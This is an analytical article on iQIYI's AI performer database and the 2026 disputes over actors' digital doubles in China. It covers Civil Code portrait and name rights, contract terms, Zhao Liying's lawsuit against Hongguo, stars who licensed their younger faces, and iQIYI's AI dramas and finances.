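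Another set of rules, which took effect on 15 July, covers AI that imitates a person in continuing emotional interaction with users. Economic Information Daily's examples include psychological support and companionship for the elderly. These rules would matter if iQIYI let fans chat with an actor's double, but they have little to do with casting the double in a film.

### Three possible disputes

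Shen Lan, the invented costume-drama actress from the earlier example of iQIYI's stages of agreement, can also show how the rules apply. Suppose first that a platform puts her name on its list without asking her, and nobody makes a double of her.

An actress's dispute with the platform is mainly about her name. Article 1012 of the Civil Code lets her decide who may use it, and Article 1014 forbids others to misappropriate it or impersonate her. Article 1017 extends this protection to well-known stage names if the use would confuse the public. Newspapers can name her when they review her dramas, because merely mentioning her is not an infringement. Her complaint would be that the platform used her name to promote its product and falsely implied that she had agreed.

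If the list also includes her photograph, she has a portrait claim as well, which is easier to prove because she only has to show unauthorised use, not that anybody was confused. The two claims can arise together, as they did in a case about an "AI companion" app whose users had created a companion with a public figure's name and picture. The Supreme People's Court chose it as a model case in 2022, and Han Kun discusses it in its guide to virtual humans. But a name on a list is not a likeness, and putting it there involves no biometric data.

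Shen could ask for removal, an apology and compensation, though the compensation would probably be small. The television actress Zhao Liying won an apology and 30,000 yuan from a household-chemicals company in a case over her name and likeness, according to 第一现场's *赵丽颖维权胜诉获赔3万* (2026). If a journalist had added Shen to the list by mistake, the platform might owe her nothing. She could then demand a correction from the news outlet under Article 1028, provided the error had harmed her reputation. Zhang Ruoyun, Yu Hewei and Wang Churan were probably never in iQIYI's database, so any complaint they made would depend on who first published their names.

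Suppose instead that Shen agreed to the listing, and a creator then makes a double of her for a fantasy series without signing a project contract. The creator has almost certainly violated her portrait right. This applies even to a sample picture made to persuade her, because the Code covers making an image as well as publishing it, though damages would be tiny if only her agent saw the picture.

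The actor's listing would not count as consent, because iQIYI told the public that every project and role needed separate authorisation. Cloning her voice would be a further violation. If the creator extracted facial measurements from her photographs, she would probably have a data-protection claim too.

Timing matters more to Shen than the number of claims, because Article 997 lets her ask a court to stop an infringement that is under way or about to happen if waiting would cause irreparable harm. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) gives the example of someone whose altered face appears in false sexual claims. A harmless fantasy role is a weaker case for urgency, so Shen might have to wait until the series comes out before suing.

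The hardest disputes arise when the actor has already signed a contract. Suppose Shen agreed years ago to let a company use her image "in all media and for all purposes", and the company now puts a digital double of her in a horror series. The outcome depends on what else the contract contains.

If the clause doesn't mention AI, Shen can argue that it covered photographs and footage of her, and that nobody had agreed to synthetic performances. Article 1021 requires the court to resolve a genuine disagreement about the clause in her favour. The Beijing voice ruling also supports her by analogy. The company would reply that "all purposes" includes synthetic performances. That argument might succeed for her image, but the company would still need separate consent for biometric data.

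If the contract has no end date, Shen can end it with reasonable notice and without giving a reason. A "permanent" licence is a harder case because the company would argue that "permanent" is an agreed duration. Shen would answer that a permanent licence she cannot end comes close to transferring a right that the law does not allow her to transfer.

If an actor agreed to a ten-year contract that expressly allows AI use, she needs just cause to end it early. The Civil Code doesn't define just cause. In *论肖像许可使用合同的法定解除*, the legal scholar Yang Xianbin (2024) proposes a narrow reading, under which performance of the contract must have caused, or be about to cause, serious emotional harm. A degrading role might meet that test, but finding AI distasteful would not. Yang would also require at least 60 days' notice and, when the reason for leaving lies with the performer, have her pay suitable compensation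 rather than full damages. Courts don't have to follow this proposal.

Under Article 15 of the Personal Information Protection Law, Shen could also withdraw her consent to the handling of her biometric data. Withdrawal wouldn't make earlier work unlawful, so the horror series could probably stay online. But the company should stop using her scans and delete them under Article 47. If deletion is technically difficult, it may only store and protect the data.

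The law is much less clear about a model trained on scans of an actor. A small fine-tuning file that exists only to reproduce the actor's face is easy to delete, and a court could reasonably treat it as the actor's data. Removing the actor's likeness from a large general model is far harder, and the company might deny that the model contains the actor's data.

### What lawyers worry about

The Shanghai lawyer Li Zhenwu, who warned in April about leaks and unauthorised retraining, said in remarks reposted by 新浪网 that the Civil Code gives performers fairly clear protection before they sign a contract, but that disputes after signing depend mainly on its terms. He thought iQIYI's promise to use a likeness in only one project could not prevent abuse once the data had gone into a model. He told AFP that an artist's digital assets might then be reused "completely outside of their control".

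Li Zhenwu is right about the technical risk, but he makes signing sound more final than it is. The rules on unclear clauses, ending a licence and withdrawing consent still apply after someone has signed. But a breach is hard to prove. Shen, like the model Qihai, couldn't tell from the outside how her face had ended up in somebody else's drama.

The lawyer Li Ya also warned Jiang that criminals could later exploit the faces and voices in AI dramas. A contract with a producer can't bind a fraudster who copies a voice from the finished episode, so it can only limit how much clean, high-quality material is available to steal.

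Published commentary offers less advice on contract terms than warnings. The terms below follow from the law and the risks described above, except for Xiao Sa's deletion clause and Li Ya's advice to check a work's content.

| Term | What it would prevent | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One named project and role, with any sequel or advertisement excluded | Reuse of the double without a new agreement | iQIYI's stated policy; Civil Code, Article 1021 |
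| No training beyond what the project needs | A general model learning the face or voice | Li Zhenwu's warning |
| Deletion by a fixed date, including fine-tuned models and voice clones | New scenes made from old files | Xiao Sa's advice |
| Approval of the script and the finished shots | A degrading role, or dialogue the actor never accepted | Li Ya's advice on content |
| No transfer of files without separate consent | Copies spreading among contractors | Personal Information Protection Law, Article 23 |
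| Access logs, notice of leaks and a fixed payment for breach | A claim failing because the actor can't prove the loss | Li Zhenwu's and Li Ya's warnings |

An end date makes clear when the permission runs out, but it also takes away the performer's right to leave at any time. A performer with enough bargaining power should ask for a short licence and the right to end it early. Newcomers may get neither, and the Code sets no minimum fee.

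### The American comparison

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, addresses many of these problems in a collective contract. Its 2023 film and television agreement was in force when iQIYI announced the database and ran until 30 June 2026. A later agreement may have changed the details.

Under that agreement, a producer who wanted to make a double with the actor's participation generally had to give 48 hours' notice. Consent had to be clear and conspicuous, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and the actor had to sign or initial it separately if it was part of a longer contract. Using the double in a different production required further consent and negotiation over pay. If the double appeared in the film the actor was hired for, the producer had to pay the actor for the days the scenes would have taken in person.

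China's separate-consent rule resembles the separate signature, and iQIYI's project-by-project policy resembles the American rule on reuse. The main difference is in pay, because Chinese law requires permission but leaves the fee to negotiation. A supporting actress could lawfully license a month's worth of acting for the price of an afternoon's scan. But the Civil Code applies to everyone, including people who have never hired an actor, while the union's contract binds only the producers who sign it.

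### Zhao Liying's lawsuit

On 10 November 2026, the Mentougou District People's Court in Beijing held an online hearing in a closely watched test of these rules, a portrait-right case brought by Zhao Liying. She sued the company that operates Hongguo, its parent Beijing Douyin Information Service, and an individual surnamed Shi. According to China Youth Daily, her side alleges that dramas on Hongguo used AI to put her features on characters, and that some used her image on their covers to attract viewers. The portal ifeng cautioned that no public court document had confirmed these details.

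Reports differ on how much she is seeking. One item on 新浪网 links a demand for 810,000 yuan to the Hongguo case, while another links it to a separate suit against a cultural company in Henan province. The second version is more likely, because the demand includes an order to stop "producing and selling" infringing products, which sounds like merchandise. DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考* gives a more plausible list of demands for the Hongguo case, including removal of the dramas, a published apology and an unspecified amount of compensation.

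The case matters to iQIYI because it concerns a platform's responsibility for what other people upload. Lin Feiran thinks Hongguo may be unable to rely on the rule that protects a platform if it deletes infringing content after a complaint, because Hongguo reviews dramas before releasing them. Lin thinks the rule may protect Douyin if it only stored the videos, unless it ignored complaints, should have noticed an obvious infringement, or spread the dramas through its recommendations. By this reasoning, iQIYI would look more like Hongguo when it reviews and releases AI dramas. An earlier Beijing Internet Court case, cited by ifeng, also supports holding a distributor responsible if it failed to make reasonable checks.

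Hongguo had meanwhile tightened its controls. On 9 November, the day before the hearing, it introduced a tool that lets creators upload proof of their rights to a character's face in advance. A week after the hearing, in figures reproduced by Guancha, Hongguo reported that by October it had blocked, removed or corrected 43,992 works suspected of infringing portrait rights, and had caught 99% of them itself before release. It also reported that a free checking tool launched in August had screened nearly 800,000 items and rejected more than 90,000.

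Those large numbers count only suspected cases, and Hongguo was a defendant when it published them. It also reported receiving more than 1,500 complaints since April and upholding about 60% of them, or roughly 900. That is about twice the 440 or so works that Hongguo would have failed to catch in advance if its 99% figure is right, though several people may have complained about the same drama. Hongguo acknowledged that creators were getting past its filters by blending faces or altering the original pictures. A creator who blends faces can also argue in court that the result isn't recognisable as anyone.

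The court does not appear to have ruled in Zhao's case by early December. A ruling against Hongguo would give platforms a strong reason to demand proof of consent before release. If the court holds only the individual defendant liable, actors will have to keep pursuing uploaders one at a time, often for sums that barely cover their legal fees.

### The regulator's campaign

Regulators can act without waiting for an actor to sue. The National Radio and Television Administration, which oversees broadcasting and online drama, began a two-month campaign on 1 November against vulgar and repetitive short dramas. According to Li's report on the Zhao case, the campaign's main targets include "face theft" and "voice theft", the popular terms for using people's faces and voices without permission.

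The campaign runs until the end of December, so there are no final results yet. The eventual totals may not be very informative, judging by the internet regulator's separate clean-up of AI services. In July the law firm Merits & Tree reported that the first phase of that clean-up had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content, but those figures don't show how many cases involved an actor's face. For the November campaign, it would be more useful to count the dramas removed for lack of consent and the producers who lost the right to upload.

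## What iQIYI and performers did from May to December 2026

After April, iQIYI published very little about its artist database. The company released AI films with authorised doubles of real actors, and in September it announced a long AI series with two young leads. Elsewhere, the best-known performers who openly licensed their faces were older stars, who licensed younger versions of themselves.

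### The database after the dispute

Yicai's count of 117 names on 21 April is still the latest public figure for the database. No later report describes iQIYI adding or removing a performer. The company may still have changed the list without announcing it, which could be checked by comparing two dated screenshots.

iQIYI mostly left performers out when it promoted Nadou Pro later in the year. Its May release covers new features and launches in Singapore, Canada and Brazil but does not mention actors. The closest Gong Yu came to mentioning performers in his prepared remarks on the August earnings call was saying that the platform "connects talent with content assets", according to the transcript *iQIYI Inc (IQ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

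In November, *爱奇艺重回Non-GAAP运营盈利* (冬晔, 2026) listed a 人才库, or "talent pool", among the sections Nadou Pro had opened, alongside markets for commissions and digital assets. This could be the April 艺人库, or "performer database", under a broader name, but it could just as well be a directory of editors and prompt writers.

In September, a Sina article about the new series stated that more than 100 performers had signed up to iQIYI's AI authorisation system, citing an official iQIYI post on Weibo. The article ends with a notice that AI wrote it, and its account of how the series was made conflicts with the director's. Yicai and DoNews both covered iQIYI's September event without mentioning the database. There is therefore no good evidence that iQIYI itself called the performers "signed" again. The AI could easily have taken the word from April's headlines, and the Weibo post would show whether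 it did.

No performer appears to have sued iQIYI over the list. Zhang Ruoyun's studio had said its legal team was handling the matter, but nothing public followed. That is unsurprising if iQIYI never listed him, though his lawyers may also have resolved the matter privately. Zhao Liying's lawsuit concerns Hongguo, not iQIYI.

The entertainment-trade outlet Guduo wrote in August that, of the six performers Liu Wenfeng had named, only Chen Zheyuan's side denied giving authorisation. Guduo doesn't quote the denial and may have taken the claim from the two weak earlier reports. Still, its article makes it somewhat more likely than the April newspapers suggested that Chen's team posted a short denial.

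### Creators, productions and a "licensed" film

iQIYI's claim of 10,000 active creators and more than 100 productions by late May looks less impressive on a close reading. The 100 productions were iQIYI's own originals, so they measure how widely the company used its tool in-house. They don't show what the 10,000 creators made. The company did not define "active", which might include somebody who logged in once to generate a picture.

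The word "supported" could also mean many things. For the 16 films in the Peter Pau programme, for instance, Nadou Pro helped with character design, scene setting and storyboards.

The releases are better evidence that people were finishing productions. By the August call, iQIYI had released 16 AI-generated mid-length dramas under revenue-sharing deals, and it released eight AI web films between July and September.

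In July, iQIYI released one of the films, 《奇谭：纸刃渡荒墟》, a fantasy of just over an hour based on Chinese supernatural folklore. TechNode's *iQIYI launches China's first licensed AIGC online story film* (2026) uses "licensed" to mean that the film had a Network Drama/Film Distribution License, the permit that China's broadcasting regulator issues before an online film can come out. After the April dispute, readers might well have assumed from the headline that actors had licensed their faces. On the earnings call, Gong also used "license" to mean this permit. The call's transcript gives the film a different English title, *Mystic Tales: The Spider Lady's Vendetta*.

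A release permit doesn't replace an actor's consent, so it doesn't show whose faces are in the film. TechNode reported that a crew of just over 20 made more than 200 visual assets, including characters, and it didn't mention any real performers. Invented faces seem the most likely explanation.

The August films are a much better test of whether actors would agree. iQIYI and the production company Changxin Media made three AI films about the youth of the main characters in *Soul Ferry*, a long-running supernatural franchise. According to 中华网's *AIGC网络故事片再上新！爱奇艺《灵魂摆渡》“浮生梦”系列电影8月22日播出* (2026), the original actors Yu Yi, Liu Zhiyang and Xiao Yin authorised the use of their likenesses and recorded the voices themselves. The makers also used motion transfer, but 中华网 doesn't identify whose movements they used.

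The producers didn't need the database to find the three actors, because they already knew who had played the parts. So the films show that iQIYI could make authorised doubles, but not that creators were finding actors through Nadou Pro.

冬晔 reports that the films also made money, together earning more than 14 million yuan in revenue share and each recovering its production costs within a week. If so, they cost less than 5 million yuan each on average, compared with the 60 million Gong gave as the low end for an ordinary film. That comparison overstates the savings from AI, because web films were always much cheaper than cinema films. Nobody has published what the three actors received.

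### Stars who licensed their younger faces

Ng Kai-wah, a 62-year-old Hong Kong actor, announced in late June that he had licensed his face as it looked at 20 to an AI production company, which would use it to make a film with the young Ng as the male lead. Guduo reports that he was happy with the result and the fee, but doesn't name the company or give the amount.

Joey Wong's case attracted more attention. She became famous for playing ghosts and spirits in Hong Kong films and had been retired for 22 years. In 2026 she licensed her likeness from her twenties to NetEase for its online game 天下. An advertisement called 《倩影》 revived several of her old roles, and by early August it had more than 2.98 million views on the video site Bilibili.

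The 2024 film *A Legend* (传说) had already used AI to make Jackie Chan look 27, and Chan joked that the AI character was more handsome than he had been. Viewers found the face stiff, and the film did badly. You Benchang, who played the eccentric monk Ji Gong on television in the 1980s, had also agreed, at 92, to a Hongguo short drama that recreated the character with digital-human technology.

| Performer | Licensed to | Use of the double | Published terms or safeguards |
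|---|---|---|---|
| Joey Wong | NetEase | One advertisement, a computer-controlled game character and game costumes | Her face aged 20–30; only those three uses |
| Ng Kai-wah | An unnamed AI production company | Lead role in one film | His face aged 20 |
| You Benchang | Makers of a Hongguo short drama | The monk Ji Gong | He was artistic director; his children's company co-produced the drama |
| Yu Yi, Liu Zhiyang, Xiao Yin | Makers of the *Soul Ferry* films | Younger versions of their old characters | They voiced the roles |

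Wong's licence is the clearest of these arrangements, since anybody can check whether NetEase has used her face elsewhere. But the published terms omit the fee, the end date and what NetEase must do with the files afterwards. You's arrangement probably gave him the most control, because his family's company helped to produce the drama.

A performer's fans may dislike an AI version even when the licence sets clear limits. Many of Wong's fans were delighted to see her, but others thought the AI version lacked her presence, and some women found her final appearance as a nine-tailed fox slightly vulgar. Wang Xiaoqi, a Beijing entertainment lawyer, told Guduo that whether a costume is ugly or tasteless is a matter of opinion, and that such a costume does not by itself damage a performer's reputation in law. Performers who care how their AI versions look therefore need a right of approval in the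 contract.

### What a face costs

Most prices quoted in the trade are for the faces of people without fans. Brokers told 北京晚报 that a working actor's face costs no more than 1,000 yuan per drama, and an ordinary person's far less.

Higher figures circulated in September, but their origin is less certain. The AI-written Sina article credits them to an Economic Daily interview with Li Ziqiang, who runs the AI business of the production company Ciwen Media. According to the article, ordinary people earn several hundred to a thousand yuan for each minute they appear in the finished work, while professional actors negotiate individually for thousands or tens of thousands.

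These rates are hard to reconcile with the brokers' prices. At 300 yuan a minute, someone on screen for ten minutes would earn 3,000 yuan, three times the most that brokers offered a working actor for a whole drama. Li may have been describing better-funded productions. The article also gives two versions of a price it attributes to the news outlet Jinyun, about 100 yuan per drama in one place and several hundred to over a thousand yuan in another. Readers would need to check the original interview before relying on any of these numbers.

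No published price exists for well-known actors. Ng said only that his pay was good. An agent trying to value an AI role in late 2026 would have had little to compare it with except the actor's usual fee.

### Why younger actors held back

A digital double of an older actor's younger self does not compete with him for work. Ng, for example, can no longer play a 20-year-old. But a 28-year-old actor who licenses a double of himself as he is now is offering producers a substitute for the work he already does, probably at a lower price.

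Wang Xiaoqi told Guduo that producers choose an actor for an AI role because the actor is already famous. Wang thinks the role uses up that fame and won't make the actor more valuable, however well the AI character does. Wang thought the arrangement would suit retired stars, who might as well earn something from fame they aren't using. It would also suit some athletes, Wang thought, since a cameo by a double could bring them work outside their sport.

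The argument is right about an actor's reputation for acting, because a director has little reason to cast someone in a demanding live role based on a performance that software produced. It is less convincing about fame, since a hit series with an actor's face in it would presumably make more people recognise them, which could help a newcomer a lot.

Guduo also lists agencies' career plans, fans' reactions and the risk to an actor's commercial value among the reasons for caution. After fans' reaction in April, actors who relied partly on advertising income had good reason to let others go first. Lawyers in Beijing and Shanghai reportedly received enquiries from performers after the dispute, but their clients were still waiting to see what happened.

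### 《不羡鸳鸯只羡仙》

Two younger performers, Shen Yujie and Chen Heyi, went first. On 22 September, iQIYI announced that they would star in 《不羡鸳鸯只羡仙》 (roughly "Envy the Immortals, Not the Lovebirds"), a fantasy romance directed by Wei Zheng, who made the popular sitcom *iPartment*. Nobody has reported whether either lead was in the database or got the part through it.

Reports disagree about what the two actors did. A commentary from the news app Toutiao, reposted by 中华网, claims that they didn't need to act and only had to "sell" their faces and the sound of their voices. The AI-written Sina article also calls the series fully AI-made and says the actors never went to a set but may have done the dubbing.

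Wei gave a very different account in a post described by the Taiwanese outlet SETN. He wrote that the crew set up large camera arrays in Shanghai and Hengdian and recorded the actors' complete performances. He said the characters' emotions and the look in their eyes came from the actors, while AI extended what the production could do with shots, settings and visual effects. In October he summed up the method for Cover News as "people perform, AI draws, people decide".

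From these accounts, the production seems to have gone like this:

1. Shen and Chen acted their scenes in front of the cameras.
2. Many cameras recorded each performance from different angles at once, which lets a team build a digital double or pick a camera angle after the actors have gone home.
3. The team used AI to make difficult images. DoNews mentions a ship sailing through a sea of clouds and an ancient world-ending battle, and credits Nadou Pro with both.
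4. Wei and his colleagues chose which results to keep.

How the second step leads to the third is unclear. The crew may have kept the footage of the actors and generated only their surroundings. Or it may have used the recordings to drive digital doubles, with a model drawing every frame, including the faces. The phrase "AI draws" suggests digital doubles, but DoNews reports extensive use of real sets and live acting, which suggests the crew kept the footage. The crew could also have used both methods, with doubles for the battles and ordinary footage for conversations.

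Wei is probably right that the actors performed. The two opposing accounts are weak, and the Toutiao commentary contradicts itself. Its second paragraph reports that more than a hundred cameras filmed the actors, but it then complains that they did all the work and still took the blame. iQIYI's label for the series, quoted by Yicai, also says that real people appear in it. Wei and iQIYI both had a reason to stress human involvement, since viewers disliked the idea of AI actors. But it would be odd to invent a camera array and two filming locations, because any member of the crew could deny them.

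It's harder to tell how much of the acting will remain on screen. If a model redraws an actress's face, it may smooth away the small movements that made her performance good. Comparing raw footage of one scene with the finished version would be better evidence than any statement.

Viewers argued about the series before they could watch it. SETN reports that some said AI might free productions from practical limits, while others asked why a drama with so much AI needed real actors' faces and thought invented characters would look better. The Toutiao commentary criticized the empty eyes, which it described as a general fault of AI dramas. Wei answered the question about real faces by saying that a human performance is the most precious thing people can give an AI.

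Explaining his motives, he told Cover News that he was anxious because AI had permanently changed short dramas within a year and he expected it to do the same to film and television. He said he wanted to find out whether people were still irreplaceable.

Wei said in late October that the team had finished a third of the series' 1,000 minutes in six months. That is about 13 minutes a week, and at that pace the rest would take until October 2027. DoNews reports that iQIYI planned three seasons, so the finished third may be roughly the first season.

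The first season does not appear to have come out by early December. On 16 November, 冬晔 reported that iQIYI still planned to release it before the end of the year. So there are no viewing figures or proper reviews yet, and the complaints so far are about the idea and the publicity.

### More AI, less revenue

iQIYI's autumn results give a first look at Gong's claim that more works would enlarge the market. 冬晔 reports that the number of new long-form titles released under revenue-sharing deals more than tripled between the second and third quarters. Revenue from such titles rose by a double-digit percentage, so it less than doubled. On those figures, revenue per new title fell by at least a third. One quarter is a short test, many of the titles were not AI-made, and some came out too late to earn much. But Gong would have liked the opposite result.

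iQIYI's total revenue fell 10% from a year earlier to about 6 billion yuan, and membership income fell 6%. Content spending fell 13% to 3.52 billion yuan. Revenue sharing explains part of that saving, because it replaces some upfront spending with payments that depend on how a title performs. AI may explain part of it too. The fall in spending is consistent with some subscribers' suspicion that AI would mean cheaper programmes, but it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

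iQIYI's shares fell 17.9% to $0.68 on 16 November, the day of the results. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, calculated that they had traded below a dollar for 25 consecutive trading days and could trigger a delisting warning from Nasdaq as early as 23 November. Huxiu blamed Hongguo, where users spent 3.8 times as long in July and August as they did on iQIYI, Tencent Video and Youku combined.

Meanwhile, iQIYI was using AI in its ordinary dramas. Wang Xiaohui, its chief content officer, said in November that nearly all of its roughly 20 long dramas in production combined filmed acting with AI. One of them, the costume drama 《天行九歌之举世无双》, is due in 2027. Actors in such productions may have to decide about AI even if they don't join a database.

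Wang Xiaoqi, the lawyer, had already seen some cases in which producers asked actors to sign an additional AI clause after filming had finished, usually for a small part of the drama. A star who refuses can cause an expensive problem, because the producer has already paid for the shoot. An actor with three scenes has much less leverage, because the producer can cut those scenes.
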